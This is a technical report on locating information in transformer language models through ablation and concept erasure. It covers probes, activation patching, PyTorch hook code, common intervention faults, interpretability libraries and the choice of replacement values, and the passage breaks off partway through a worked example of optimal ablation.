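# Ablation and concept erasure for locating information in neural networks

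## What it means to locate information in a network

Ablation and concept erasure are two experimental methods for finding where a trained neural network uses a piece of information. In both, a researcher removes something inside the network while it processes an input, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the output with that of the intact network. Ablation removes a part of the network, such as a layer. Concept erasure leaves the network's parts in place but removes one property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the numbers those parts produce. Both methods belong to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers mostly apply them to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

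### A forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector of fixed width, the residual stream. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first from an attention sub-layer and then from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sub-layer. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream that enters layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the two steps as

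$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After any layer, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus everything the sub-layers have added so far, so a later sub-layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

The attention sub-layer moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. In a model that generates text from left to right, each head compares the current position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that position and all earlier ones, giving each a score. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the "value" vectors at those positions. The result passes through another linear map and is added to the stream at the current position. The MLP sub-layer processes each position separately.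 It maps the stream to a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back. The neurons are the entries of the wider vector after the nonlinear function is applied.

Modern models also normalise the stream before each sub-layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a variant used in many recent models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the final layer, an unembedding matrix turns the last position's stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

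In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP sub-layer and one for the embedding, which they can do because the unembedding is linear. This decomposition is why it makes sense to talk about removing a single component. But removing a component also changes the input of every later component and the number by which normalisation divides, so the effect on the output is rarely just the one missing term.

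### Four meanings of "the information is in layer 12"

Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and a researcher reports that the grammatical number of "keys" is in layer 12. This claim could mean four different things.

It could mean that the layer's activations encode the number, so that it can be read from them. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the activations. A linear probe fits a matrix $W$ and a bias $b$ on labelled examples and predicts the property from $Wh + b$. Even a high accuracy needs a baseline, because the probe itself can learn the task. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word type gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus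 its accuracy on the control task, and it can be small. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a layer at which a probe reached 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task.

A stronger reading is that layer 12 computes the number from inputs that did not yet contain it in that form. A probe on the residual stream cannot establish this, because the stream carries forward whatever layer 3 wrote. Showing that the readable quantity looks like a step in a sensible algorithm does little to strengthen the case. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to report the digit at position $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$, which is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$. Linear probes on the stream at the token that holds $D$ recovered the intermediate quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96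 (1 would be perfect). Although this quotient looks like a step in long division, much of the same information was readable in untrained copies of the network with random weights.

The third meaning is that the later computation uses the information from layer 12, and would produce something else if the information there were different. Darade and Thorat tested this as well, by replacing what the output positions read from the $D$ token with what those positions would have read on another input. When the other input differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, no answer changed. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of answers switched to the other input's answer. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the output positions were not reading the quotient from that token, even though a probe could easily do so.

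A network stores information in its weights, which persist between inputs, while activations exist only during a forward pass. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" does not contain the word "Rome", so the network must supply it from its weights. Barez and colleagues review work that treats MLP sub-layers as memories for such facts and uses interventions to choose which sub-layers to edit. They also warn that a component with a strong effect may hold only a small part of the mechanism. If removing a component's output changes the answer, the forward pass needed that output, but the component may not store the fact. It could be an attention head that only carries "Rome" from one position to another.

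Ablation and erasure are tests of use. What they imply about computation or storage takes further argument.

### Readable and unused

Nested brackets give a small example of the difference between information that a probe can read from a network and information that the network uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, a network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, but it does not need the depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point. A probe could still read depth from the networks, and on the harder versions of the task its predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Deleting the directions that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy on those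 versions. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

Sharma and colleagues found no effect when they edited the residual stream, but this does not show that the depth and distance directions are unused throughout the network. When they intervened inside the head, on its queries and keys, they found that these directions do help determine where attention goes.

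When a network carries information it doesn't need, this is often because the information came in with the input and nothing removed it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Most of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings. With randomly initialised embeddings in an otherwise similar network, the probe reached only 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

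The gap between how readable a direction is and how much it affects the output varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions for relations between a concept and its parent category. In two Llama models, the directions were readable and fairly effective at changing the predicted word. In Qwen3 14B, they were often readable but only weakly effective.

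A network cannot use a property from a site where the activations carry no trace of it, because no later step can restore information that its own input lacks. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use. A failed linear probe does not prove that the property is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear map cannot extract.

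### Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

A probe score measures correlation. Suppose layer 5 detects that "keys" is plural, and its output reaches both layer 12 and, by a separate route, the final logits. A probe at layer 12 would find the plural and perfectly predict that the model outputs "are", even if layer 12 had no effect on that output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point that observations of this kind are equally consistent with a layer affecting the output and with it having no effect. To find out which is true of layer 12, a researcher has to change its activation while leaving everything before it unchanged.

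*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines interventions on a network exactly. It treats the network as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from others. A "hard" intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant, and all downstream variables are then recomputed with their usual functions. Overwriting an attention head's output with a fixed vector fits this definition. Concept erasure belongs to a broader class of interventions defined in the paper, in which the new value may depend on the old one.

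Such experiments can show whether a part of a network is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The part is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the part's contribution is removed. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when that part alone carries the relevant information. Researchers usually test sufficiency by activation patching, in which they run the network on a corrupted input, insert the part's activation from a clean run, and check whether this restores the right answer.

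A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary circuits. In the first, component C produces the answer only if it receives signals from both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing, so each is necessary but not sufficient. In the second, C needs a signal from only one of them, so each is sufficient but not necessary. An experimenter who removes components one at a time from this second circuit will wrongly conclude that neither A nor B contributes. Whenever removing a single component has no effect, the reason may be that another component can supply the signal instead.

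Occasionally a part is both necessary and sufficient. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined AION-1, a transformer that takes brightness measurements and an image of a galaxy as input. The galaxy's redshift (a stand-in for its distance) can be predicted from the model's activations. Swapping in another galaxy's image lowered the $R^2$ of the predictions from 0.931 to −0.13, which is worse than guessing the average every time. Restoring the first layer's clean contribution brought it back to 0.931, and corrupting only that contribution in a clean run lowered it to −0.11. None of the other eleven layers was both necessary and sufficient by itself.

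Most results are less clear-cut. Barez and colleagues report that a proposed circuit (a connected set of components) typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. Both terms are also relative to the edit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which a patch changed the answer by activating a dormant route. The edited direction controlled the output, but the experiment had not found the mechanism the network normally uses.

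### Removing a component and erasing a concept

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the particular input, so it removes everything the component writes about that input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a prompt about the Colosseum, activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If an ablation ruins the answer, the loss of any of these could be the reason. Ablating the component also can't settle whether the network needs a given property, because other components may have written the same information to the residual stream.

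Concept erasure edits the activations at a site so that one property is no longer linearly readable there, while aiming to leave the rest unchanged. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation, and derives the edit that achieves this with the least average change. Applied to the residual stream, the edit removes the property's linear trace regardless of which earlier component put it there, so it does not identify that component. A nonlinear trace can survive the edit.

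Zhang and colleagues used ablation and concept erasure on AION-1. A probe read a galaxy's spatial extent best from one head in the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.767 against 0.643 for the next best head. Ablating that head had a negligible effect on redshift prediction. But erasing the direction for spatial extent from the whole layer's output supported earlier evidence from altered images that the predictions depend on this property. The information was spread over several heads, so ablation alone might have led researchers to dismiss it.

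### Measures and testable claims

"The output changed" needs a number. Four measures are common:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network's answer is correct.
- Loss, for a language model, is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.
- Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, for instance "are" minus "is".
- KL divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, measures how far the edited network's output distribution $Q$ departs from the intact network's $P$.

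Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so it can miss a component that contributes steadily and attribute the whole effect to the one that pushes the answer across. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but they warn that indiscriminate damage can raise it by lowering the wrong answer's logit. KL divergence reflects every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. The choice of metric can also change which location appears important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, and the last token of the subject stood out much more when they measured probability instead of logit difference.

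A claim about location becomes testable once it names the information, the site, the behaviour, the measure and the control:

> In this model, on these inputs, removing *this information* at *this site* changes *this behaviour*, according to *this measure*, by more than *this control* does.

For the sentence about the keys, a filled-in version might cover sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb. The claim would be that erasing the subject's number from the residual stream after layer 12, at the last token before the verb, lowers the logit difference between "are" and "is" by more than an equally large edit along a random direction does. In an ablation, the information is the hardest entry to fill in, because the edit does not single out any one property and the inputs have to be chosen to do so. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability,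 recommends that researchers also state their assumptions, such as that the edit activates no dormant pathway and that the measure captures the behaviour in question.

The control is the entry most easily left out, and it can change the conclusion. When Sharma and colleagues removed the few directions that encode distance between brackets, accuracy barely changed, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it substantially. For the claim about the keys, if the random edit reduced the logit difference by as much as the targeted edit, the drop would show only that layer 12 is easy to damage.

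## Intervening during a forward pass

To test a claim like the one about "keys", a researcher needs to edit activations while the network runs. The usual tool is a hook, a function that the software calls each time a particular part of the network runs. With hooks, the researcher doesn't have to change the model's code.

Most open language models run in PyTorch, a library that builds networks out of modules. A module can be anything from a whole layer to a single weight matrix. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) describes two kinds of hook for the forward pass. A pre-hook runs just before its module and can change the input, while a forward hook runs just after it and can change the output. If a hook returns a value, the rest of the pass uses it. If it returns nothing, the pass continues unchanged, so a hook can also be used just to record activations.

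An experiment has six steps:

1. Run the intact model in evaluation mode, which switches off random operations such as dropout. Record the output and the activations at the candidate sites.
2. Choose the site: the layer, the point within it and the token positions.
3. Attach a hook to the module whose input or output is that site.
4. Run the model again on the same input, letting everything after the site work from the edited value.
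5. Compute the measure for both runs and subtract, input by input, before averaging.
6. Detach the hook and confirm that the model gives its original output again.

### Writing the edit

To skip a layer, the researcher makes its output equal its input. Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, write a layer as the incoming stream plus an update, $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. Setting the update $F_\ell$ to zero leaves

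$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}.$$

Setting a layer's *output* to zero is far more destructive than zeroing its update, because it deletes the whole residual stream, including the embedding and everything earlier layers added. The mistake is easy to make because a layer's module usually returns the stream, not the update.

An attention or MLP module does return an update, so here zero is the right value for removing the contribution. (Other replacement values are often better, for reasons that belong to the next section.) With the attention sub-layer zeroed, the layer becomes

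$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

and with the MLP sub-layer zeroed it becomes $h_\ell = h'_\ell$, the stream as attention left it. In the attention case the MLP sub-layer still runs, but on an input it would not normally receive.

A single head needs more care. Each head $i$ produces a short vector $z_i$, its weighted sum of value vectors. The model joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, this is the same as cutting $W_O$ into one block of rows per head and adding up the products:

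$$\mathrm{Attn}_\ell = \sum_i z_i W_O^{i}.$$

Setting $z_k = 0$ removes exactly one term of the sum. The edit must come before the multiplication, because every entry of the output mixes all the heads. In ordinary PyTorch code, the edit is a pre-hook on the output matrix that zeroes entries $k d$ to $(k+1)d - 1$ of its input, where $d$ is the width of one head and heads are numbered from 0. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability experiments, gives the heads their own axis at a site called `hook_z`, and the example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* removes head 3 with `activation[:, :, 3, :] = 0`.

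Two details can make comparisons between heads and sub-layers misleading. GPT-2 adds a constant bias vector after $W_O$, so zeroing every head leaves the bias in place, while zeroing the sub-layer removes it. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so zeroing a shared value vector removes the whole group's contribution, while zeroing $z_k$ still removes one head.

Removing a concept direction is a projection. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 and $m$ the mean activation at the site. The edit is

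$$h' = h - \big(v \cdot (h - m)\big)\,v.$$

The number in brackets is how far this activation lies from the average along $v$, and the edit subtracts that amount. Taking the dot product of both sides with $v$, and using $v \cdot v = 1$, gives $v \cdot h' = v \cdot m$. Every input now has the same component along $v$, and all components at right angles to $v$ are unchanged. Leaving out $m$ would set the component to zero, which may be a value the later layers never receive in normal operation. The formula in *LEACE* has the same form but multiplies $h - m$ by a matrix that accounts for correlations between directions.

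### A sketch in PyTorch

The code below applies a layer skip and a projection to GPT-2. Each prompt is a film review followed by "Sentiment:", and the code measures the logit of " positive" minus the logit of " negative". The sentiment direction is the difference between the average activations for positive and negative reviews.

```python
import torch
from contextlib import contextmanager
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

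torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).float().eval()
layer = model.transformer.h[6]        # seventh layer, counting from 0

def get(out):                         # the stream may come inside a tuple
    return out[0] if isinstance(out, tuple) else out

def put(out, h):
    return (h, *out[1:]) if isinstance(out, tuple) else h

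@contextmanager
def hooked(module, fn):               # attach, run, always detach
    handle = module.register_forward_hook(fn, with_kwargs=True)
    try:
        yield
    finally:
        handle.remove()

def skip(module, args, kwargs, out):  # output = input
    return put(out, args[0] if args else kwargs["hidden_states"])

def project(v, m, where=slice(None)): # h - (v.(h - m)) v
    def hook(module, args, kwargs, out):
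        h = get(out).clone()
        x = h[:, where].float()
        h[:, where] = (x - ((x - m) @ v)[..., None] * v).to(h.dtype)
        return put(out, h)
    return hook

def run(text):                        # logits at the last token
    batch = tok(text, return_tensors="pt")
    return model(**batch, use_cache=False).logits[0, -1]

def read(text):                       # stream after the layer, last token
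    kept = []
    def save(module, args, kwargs, out):
        kept.append(get(out)[0, -1].float().clone())
    with hooked(layer, save):
        run(text)
    return kept[0]

good, bad = tok.encode(" positive")[0], tok.encode(" negative")[0]
def score(text):
    logits = run(text)
    return (logits[good] - logits[bad]).item()

# pos_prompts and neg_prompts: lists of labelled prompts
pos = torch.stack([read(t) for t in pos_prompts]).mean(0)
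neg = torch.stack([read(t) for t in neg_prompts]).mean(0)
m = (pos + neg) / 2
v = (pos - neg) / (pos - neg).norm()

# prompt: a review that is in neither list
last = slice(-1, None)
clean = score(prompt)
with hooked(layer, skip):
    skipped = score(prompt)
with hooked(layer, project(v, m, last)):
    erased = score(prompt)
```

The skip saves no time, since the layer still runs and the hook discards its result. The code sets `with_kwargs=True` because some models pass the stream to their layers by name, and a hook otherwise receives only positional arguments, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. The skip acts at every token, while the projection acts only at the last one, where the code measured $v$ and $m$.

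### What each choice of site changes in the claim

Each sub-layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so an experimenter can edit either the stream or the copy. An edit to the stream after layer 7 reaches all later sub-layers, and a drop in the score supports the claim that something downstream uses sentiment from that point. An edit to the normalised input of layer 8's MLP sub-layer leaves the sentiment in the stream unchanged, so a drop supports the narrower claim that this sub-layer uses sentiment.

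A direction measured at one of these sites is wrong at the other. With RMSNorm, the learned scales $\gamma$ turn a difference along $v$ in the stream into a difference along $\gamma \odot v$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The researcher has to measure $v$ and $m$ again after changing sites.

An edit to the residual stream can also alter unrelated information, because it changes the divisor used in normalisation. Suppose the component along $v$ makes up 19% of a vector's squared length and the edit sets it to zero. The vector shrinks to 0.9 of its former length, so after RMSNorm all its other components are about 11% larger than they would have been without the edit. If the edit instead sets the component to a nonzero mean, the component still varies between inputs after normalisation, because the divisor does.

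The choice of token positions matters just as much. If projecting at the last token leaves the score unchanged, sentiment could still reach the answer, because attention heads in later layers can copy it from the words of the review. The result shows only that the answer did not depend on this direction at the last token at that depth. Projecting at every position also blocks the other routes through that layer, so a drop in the score supports a claim about the layer's stream as a whole but doesn't identify which token mattered. It also requires a $v$ and $m$ measured over all positions. In many models the first token has far larger activations than the rest, so it is worth checking whether that token dominates the mean.

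When the model generates text, the researcher must also decide how long the edit lasts. A model normally processes the whole prompt in one pass and then one new token per pass, reusing the keys and values it saved for earlier tokens. A hook that edits position −1 therefore changes the activations at the last prompt token on the first pass and at each generated token on later passes. To edit only the prompt, the hook can check that the pass contains more than one position. Later tokens will still attend to keys and values computed from the edited prompt.

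Editing activations only at the prompt tokens tests whether the continuation depends on what the model extracted while reading the prompt. Editing them at every step also prevents the model from recovering the property from its own output. If it has written "a wonderful film", for example, it could otherwise read the sentiment from those words. The edited and intact runs soon produce different texts, which makes their later tokens hard to compare. Feeding both runs the same continuation and comparing the probabilities they assign to its tokens avoids this problem.

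After an edit at one layer, later layers may rebuild the property from traces that the projection left. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. *LEACE* addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which applies an eraser at each layer in sequence. A drop after scrubbing is good evidence that the model uses the property somewhere, but it doesn't show where. Editing a single layer, or a short run of layers, can help locate the use, but may miss it if the model can compensate for the edit.

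### Faults and how they show

A broken intervention often produces plausible results. The easiest fault to recognise is a hook that never fires, because the edited logits then match the clean ones to the last digit. An edit that takes effect nearly always changes the final decimals, even if the model doesn't use the edited information. A hook may not fire because the code calls a module's `forward()` function directly, which bypasses its hooks. Another cause is `torch.compile`, which turns a model into faster code but by default does not detect hooks added or removed after compiling, as Constable (2023) explains in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*. Attaching the hooks before compiling solves this if they never change. Otherwise the researcher can set `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False`, which slows the model somewhat, or run the uncompiled model. A hook function that builds an edited copy but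 does not return it also leaves the logits unchanged.

The opposite fault is a hook that stays attached after the run it was meant for. The "clean" score then changes during a session, which makes every later comparison wrong. TransformerLens automatically removes hooks after `run_with_hooks`, but not those that a user attached with `add_hook`.

An edit can change the wrong values because a layer's module may return either the stream itself or a tuple whose first item is the stream, depending on the software version. The documentation for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, another interpretability library, describes GPT-2 layers as returning tuples and uses `output[0][:] = 0` to zero a layer's output. The documentation for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, treats the same output as a plain tensor. The old line still runs in that version, but `output[0]` now selects the first prompt in the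 batch, so the edit changes only that prompt. With a batch of one, the edit still zeroes the whole output, so the error would go unnoticed.

If a researcher runs the prompt unedited, keeps the cached keys and values, and then attaches a hook for the next token, the later layers still read the clean prompt, so the edit's effect looks smaller than it should. To check for this error, the researcher can rerun the full text with the cache off and the same edit at all positions. The logits from the two runs should match to within rounding. If the cache is off during generation, the model reprocesses the prompt at every step, so a hook that acts only on the first pass has no effect on later ones.

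When prompts of different lengths share a batch, the software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, often on the right. Position −1 is then a dummy token for every prompt except the longest, and an edit there doesn't change the answer. The sign of this error is that a prompt's result depends on which other prompts are in its batch. Dummy tokens also distort $m$ if the average includes them. The attention mask, which marks the real tokens, gives the position of each prompt's last real token. With padding on the left, −1 is the correct index, but a model with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, then needs position numbers that start at the first real token.

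With low numerical precision, a component that an ablation should set to a constant can still vary slightly. The common format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 its representable values are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to an entry of 300 changes nothing. Computing the projection in 32-bit precision helps, but converting the result back can still move the component along $v$ by up to 0.4% of the vector's length. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, can amplify such errors because a tiny change may select a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral, a model of this type, the logit errors in half precision relative to the default model had a standard deviation of about 0.002, so an effect of that size can't be distinguished from numerical error.

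Parallel layers change the meaning of a sub-layer ablation. In GPT-J and the Pythia models, attention and MLP both read the stream that enters the layer:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

When a layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel, there is no intermediate stream $h'_\ell$ between them. Zeroing attention therefore leaves the same layer's MLP output unchanged, and a researcher can use this to recognise the design. In a sequential model, the same ablation also changes the MLP output, so its effects are not directly comparable between the two designs.

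Names can mislead too. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the output of the attention sub-layer and once as the residual stream after attention, which are different vectors. Addition settles which one a given model returns. The stream entering a layer, plus the attention output, plus the MLP output, must equal the stream leaving it. (Models that normalise a sub-layer's output before adding it need the normalised values in this sum.)

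### Tests to run first

Several of these faults would survive a careful reading of the code, so it is worth testing the intervention before looking at any results. Using the functions above:

```python
# 1. An edit that changes nothing leaves the output identical.
with hooked(layer, project(torch.zeros_like(v), m, last)):
    assert score(prompt) == clean

# 2. After the edit, the component along v equals its mean.
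edit = project(v, m, last)
with hooked(layer, edit):
    once = read(prompt)
assert abs((once - m) @ v) < 1e-4 * once.norm()

# 3. Projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once.
with hooked(layer, edit), hooked(layer, edit):
    twice = read(prompt)
assert (once - twice).norm() < 1e-4 * once.norm()

# 4. No hook is still attached.
assert score(prompt) == clean
```

Test 1 passes a zero vector through the real editing code, so it checks the indexing, the conversion between number formats and the repacking of the output. If the test fails, the researcher should run the intact model twice. If those two runs disagree, the likely cause is dropout or another source of randomness, not the hook.

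Test 1 passes even if the hook never fires, so test 2 must follow it. The `read` function attaches its hook after the edit hook, and PyTorch calls hooks in the order they were attached, so `read` receives the edited stream. Tests 2 and 3 also detect a direction whose length is not 1. If $v$ had length 2, the edit would subtract four times the deviation from the mean, leaving −3 times the original deviation. A second projection would leave 9 times the original. Models in bfloat16 need looser tolerances.

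When a layer is skipped, the stream after it should exactly equal the stream before it. To check that an edit is applied at the right position, a researcher can make a large, finite edit at one token in the middle of a prompt. In a left-to-right model, the logits at earlier tokens must stay the same, and those at the edited token should change. To test the padding, the researcher can run a few prompts one at a time and then as a batch. The scores should match up to rounding.

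### Software in late 2026

Plain PyTorch hooks work on any model without an extra layer of software, but the researcher has to find the right module, unpack its output and remove the hook. Module names also differ between model families. GPT-2 keeps its layers in `transformer.h`, while Llama keeps them in `model.layers`.

TransformerLens gives every site a uniform name. `run_with_cache` returns the logits and the stored activations, and `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for a single pass. Versions before 3.0 reimplemented each architecture in the library's own code, so adding a model took considerable work, and the result could differ subtly from the original. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, which wraps the original Hugging Face model and at release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The older loader, `HookedTransformer`,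 still works throughout version 3, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

The change affects stored directions as well as code. The old loader rewrote the weights by default. For example, it folded the learned scales of normalisation into the following matrix and centred the weights that write to the residual stream. These rewrites preserve the model's predictions but change its activations. The bridge loads the original weights, so a sentiment direction computed with the old loader may not match the activations of the same model loaded through the bridge. TransformerLens provides `enable_compatibility_mode()` for restoring the old coordinates.

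nnsight, a library that began at Northeastern University, lets researchers intervene without registering hooks. Inside a `with model.trace(...)` block, ordinary Python statements read or overwrite a module's output, and the library runs them when the model reaches that module. The statements must follow the order of the forward pass, and version 0.6.2 raised an error if code accessed layer 2 after layer 5. A less obvious problem in that version was that code placed after an unbounded loop over generation steps never ran. The current documentation uses a loop with a fixed range instead. The library also has a `skip()` function and supports persistent edits. The same code can run on NDIF, a remote service that hosts models too large for the researcher's own machine.

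In *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, Dumas describes nnterp, which is built on nnsight and standardises module names while keeping the Hugging Face implementations.

*pyvene: A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions* describes a more declarative library, in which the researcher specifies an intervention as a Python dictionary that can be saved and shared through Hugging Face. One specification can apply interventions at several locations, in parallel or in sequence, and at particular steps of generation. Version 0.1.8 works on any PyTorch model, including recurrent networks and Mamba, an architecture without attention, so researchers can use it to compare transformers with other architectures.

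## Choosing what replaces a removed activation

Every ablation has to supply a replacement value, because the later layers still compute with whatever is in the removed activation's place. The simplest value is zero, which is equivalent to deleting the component because it adds nothing to the residual stream. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral input for the later layers. For example, an attention head might write nearly the same large vector on every prompt, and training will have fitted the later layers to its presence. Zeroing the head removes this fixed vector along with the part that varies between prompts, so the measured damage includes the effects of removing both.

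### The replacements in use

Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$. The main options are:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the average of $A$ over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses $A(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random from that set.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the component's output on an edited copy of $x$, in which the researcher has changed only the information under study, such as the names in a sentence.
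- Noise replacement adds random Gaussian noise to $A(x)$, or to the token embeddings that feed the network.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises the ablated model's average loss.

Other replacement values include the average over counterfactual inputs and the neuron's most common value, which *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tests. Names also vary between papers. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for patching in activations from a paired corrupted prompt, which this report calls counterfactual ablation.

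With zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, the replacement is independent of the current input $x$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these total ablations. Counterfactual and noise replacements are partial ablations because they can carry information about $x$. A counterfactual activation comes from an edited prompt that shares most of its words with the original, and a noisy activation is the original activation with noise added.

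Mean and resample ablations remove information that varies across the reference set and preserve what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. For the earlier prompt about the Colosseum, ablating with similar prompts about other landmarks would remove only the landmark's identity, while ablating with general web text would remove the topic as well. Choosing the set carefully therefore makes it easier to tell which information an ablation removed.

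### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson want to know how well the model could have done on a task without the component. An ablation can hurt performance through deletion, in which the later layers lose information about the input, or through spoofing, in which the replacement gives them false information. Only the harm from deletion bears on their question. Spoofing may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or the false information may conflict with what other components have written, giving the later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

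Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to distinguish two inputs, and always gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original output would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserted the component's activation from the other input, the model would give the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence would be infinite.

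The inserted activation in this example is normal, so Li and Janson's distinction differs from the more common worry that interventions push a network into unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention do this, and that the effect is sometimes harmless but sometimes activates hidden pathways. By Li and Janson's account, an unnatural activation does no harm if the later layers handle it as they would the original. Spoofing can occur even with a natural activation, if it belongs to another input.

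### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's output, $M_A(x, a)$ for its output when the component is set to $a$, and $L$ for the loss between the two. Averaged over inputs $X$ from the task, the loss for a fixed replacement is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big].$$

Optimal ablation uses the value $a^*$ that minimises $g$, and its loss gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)$. Now take any other method that draws a replacement $R$ independently of $X$. Once $R$ has come out as some value $r$, the inputs still follow their usual distribution, so the average loss is $g(r)$. Averaging over the draws gives

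$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_R[g(R)] \;\ge\; g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}},$$

because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value that $g$ can take. Zero and mean ablation are the cases in which $R$ never varies. The argument does not cover counterfactual ablation, where $R$ depends on $X$.

The optimal constant also carries no information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole excess $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$ to spoofing. The optimal gap $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ may include some spoofing too, because no constant is neutral if every value a component can take conveys specific information to the later layers.

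A small example shows the sizes involved. Suppose a component writes 4 or 6 with equal chance, the later computation is linear (here it just passes the number on), and the loss is the squared difference from the original output. A constant $a$ then costs

$$g(a) = \tfrac12(a-4)^2 + \tfrac12(a-6)^2 = (a-5)^2 + 1.$$

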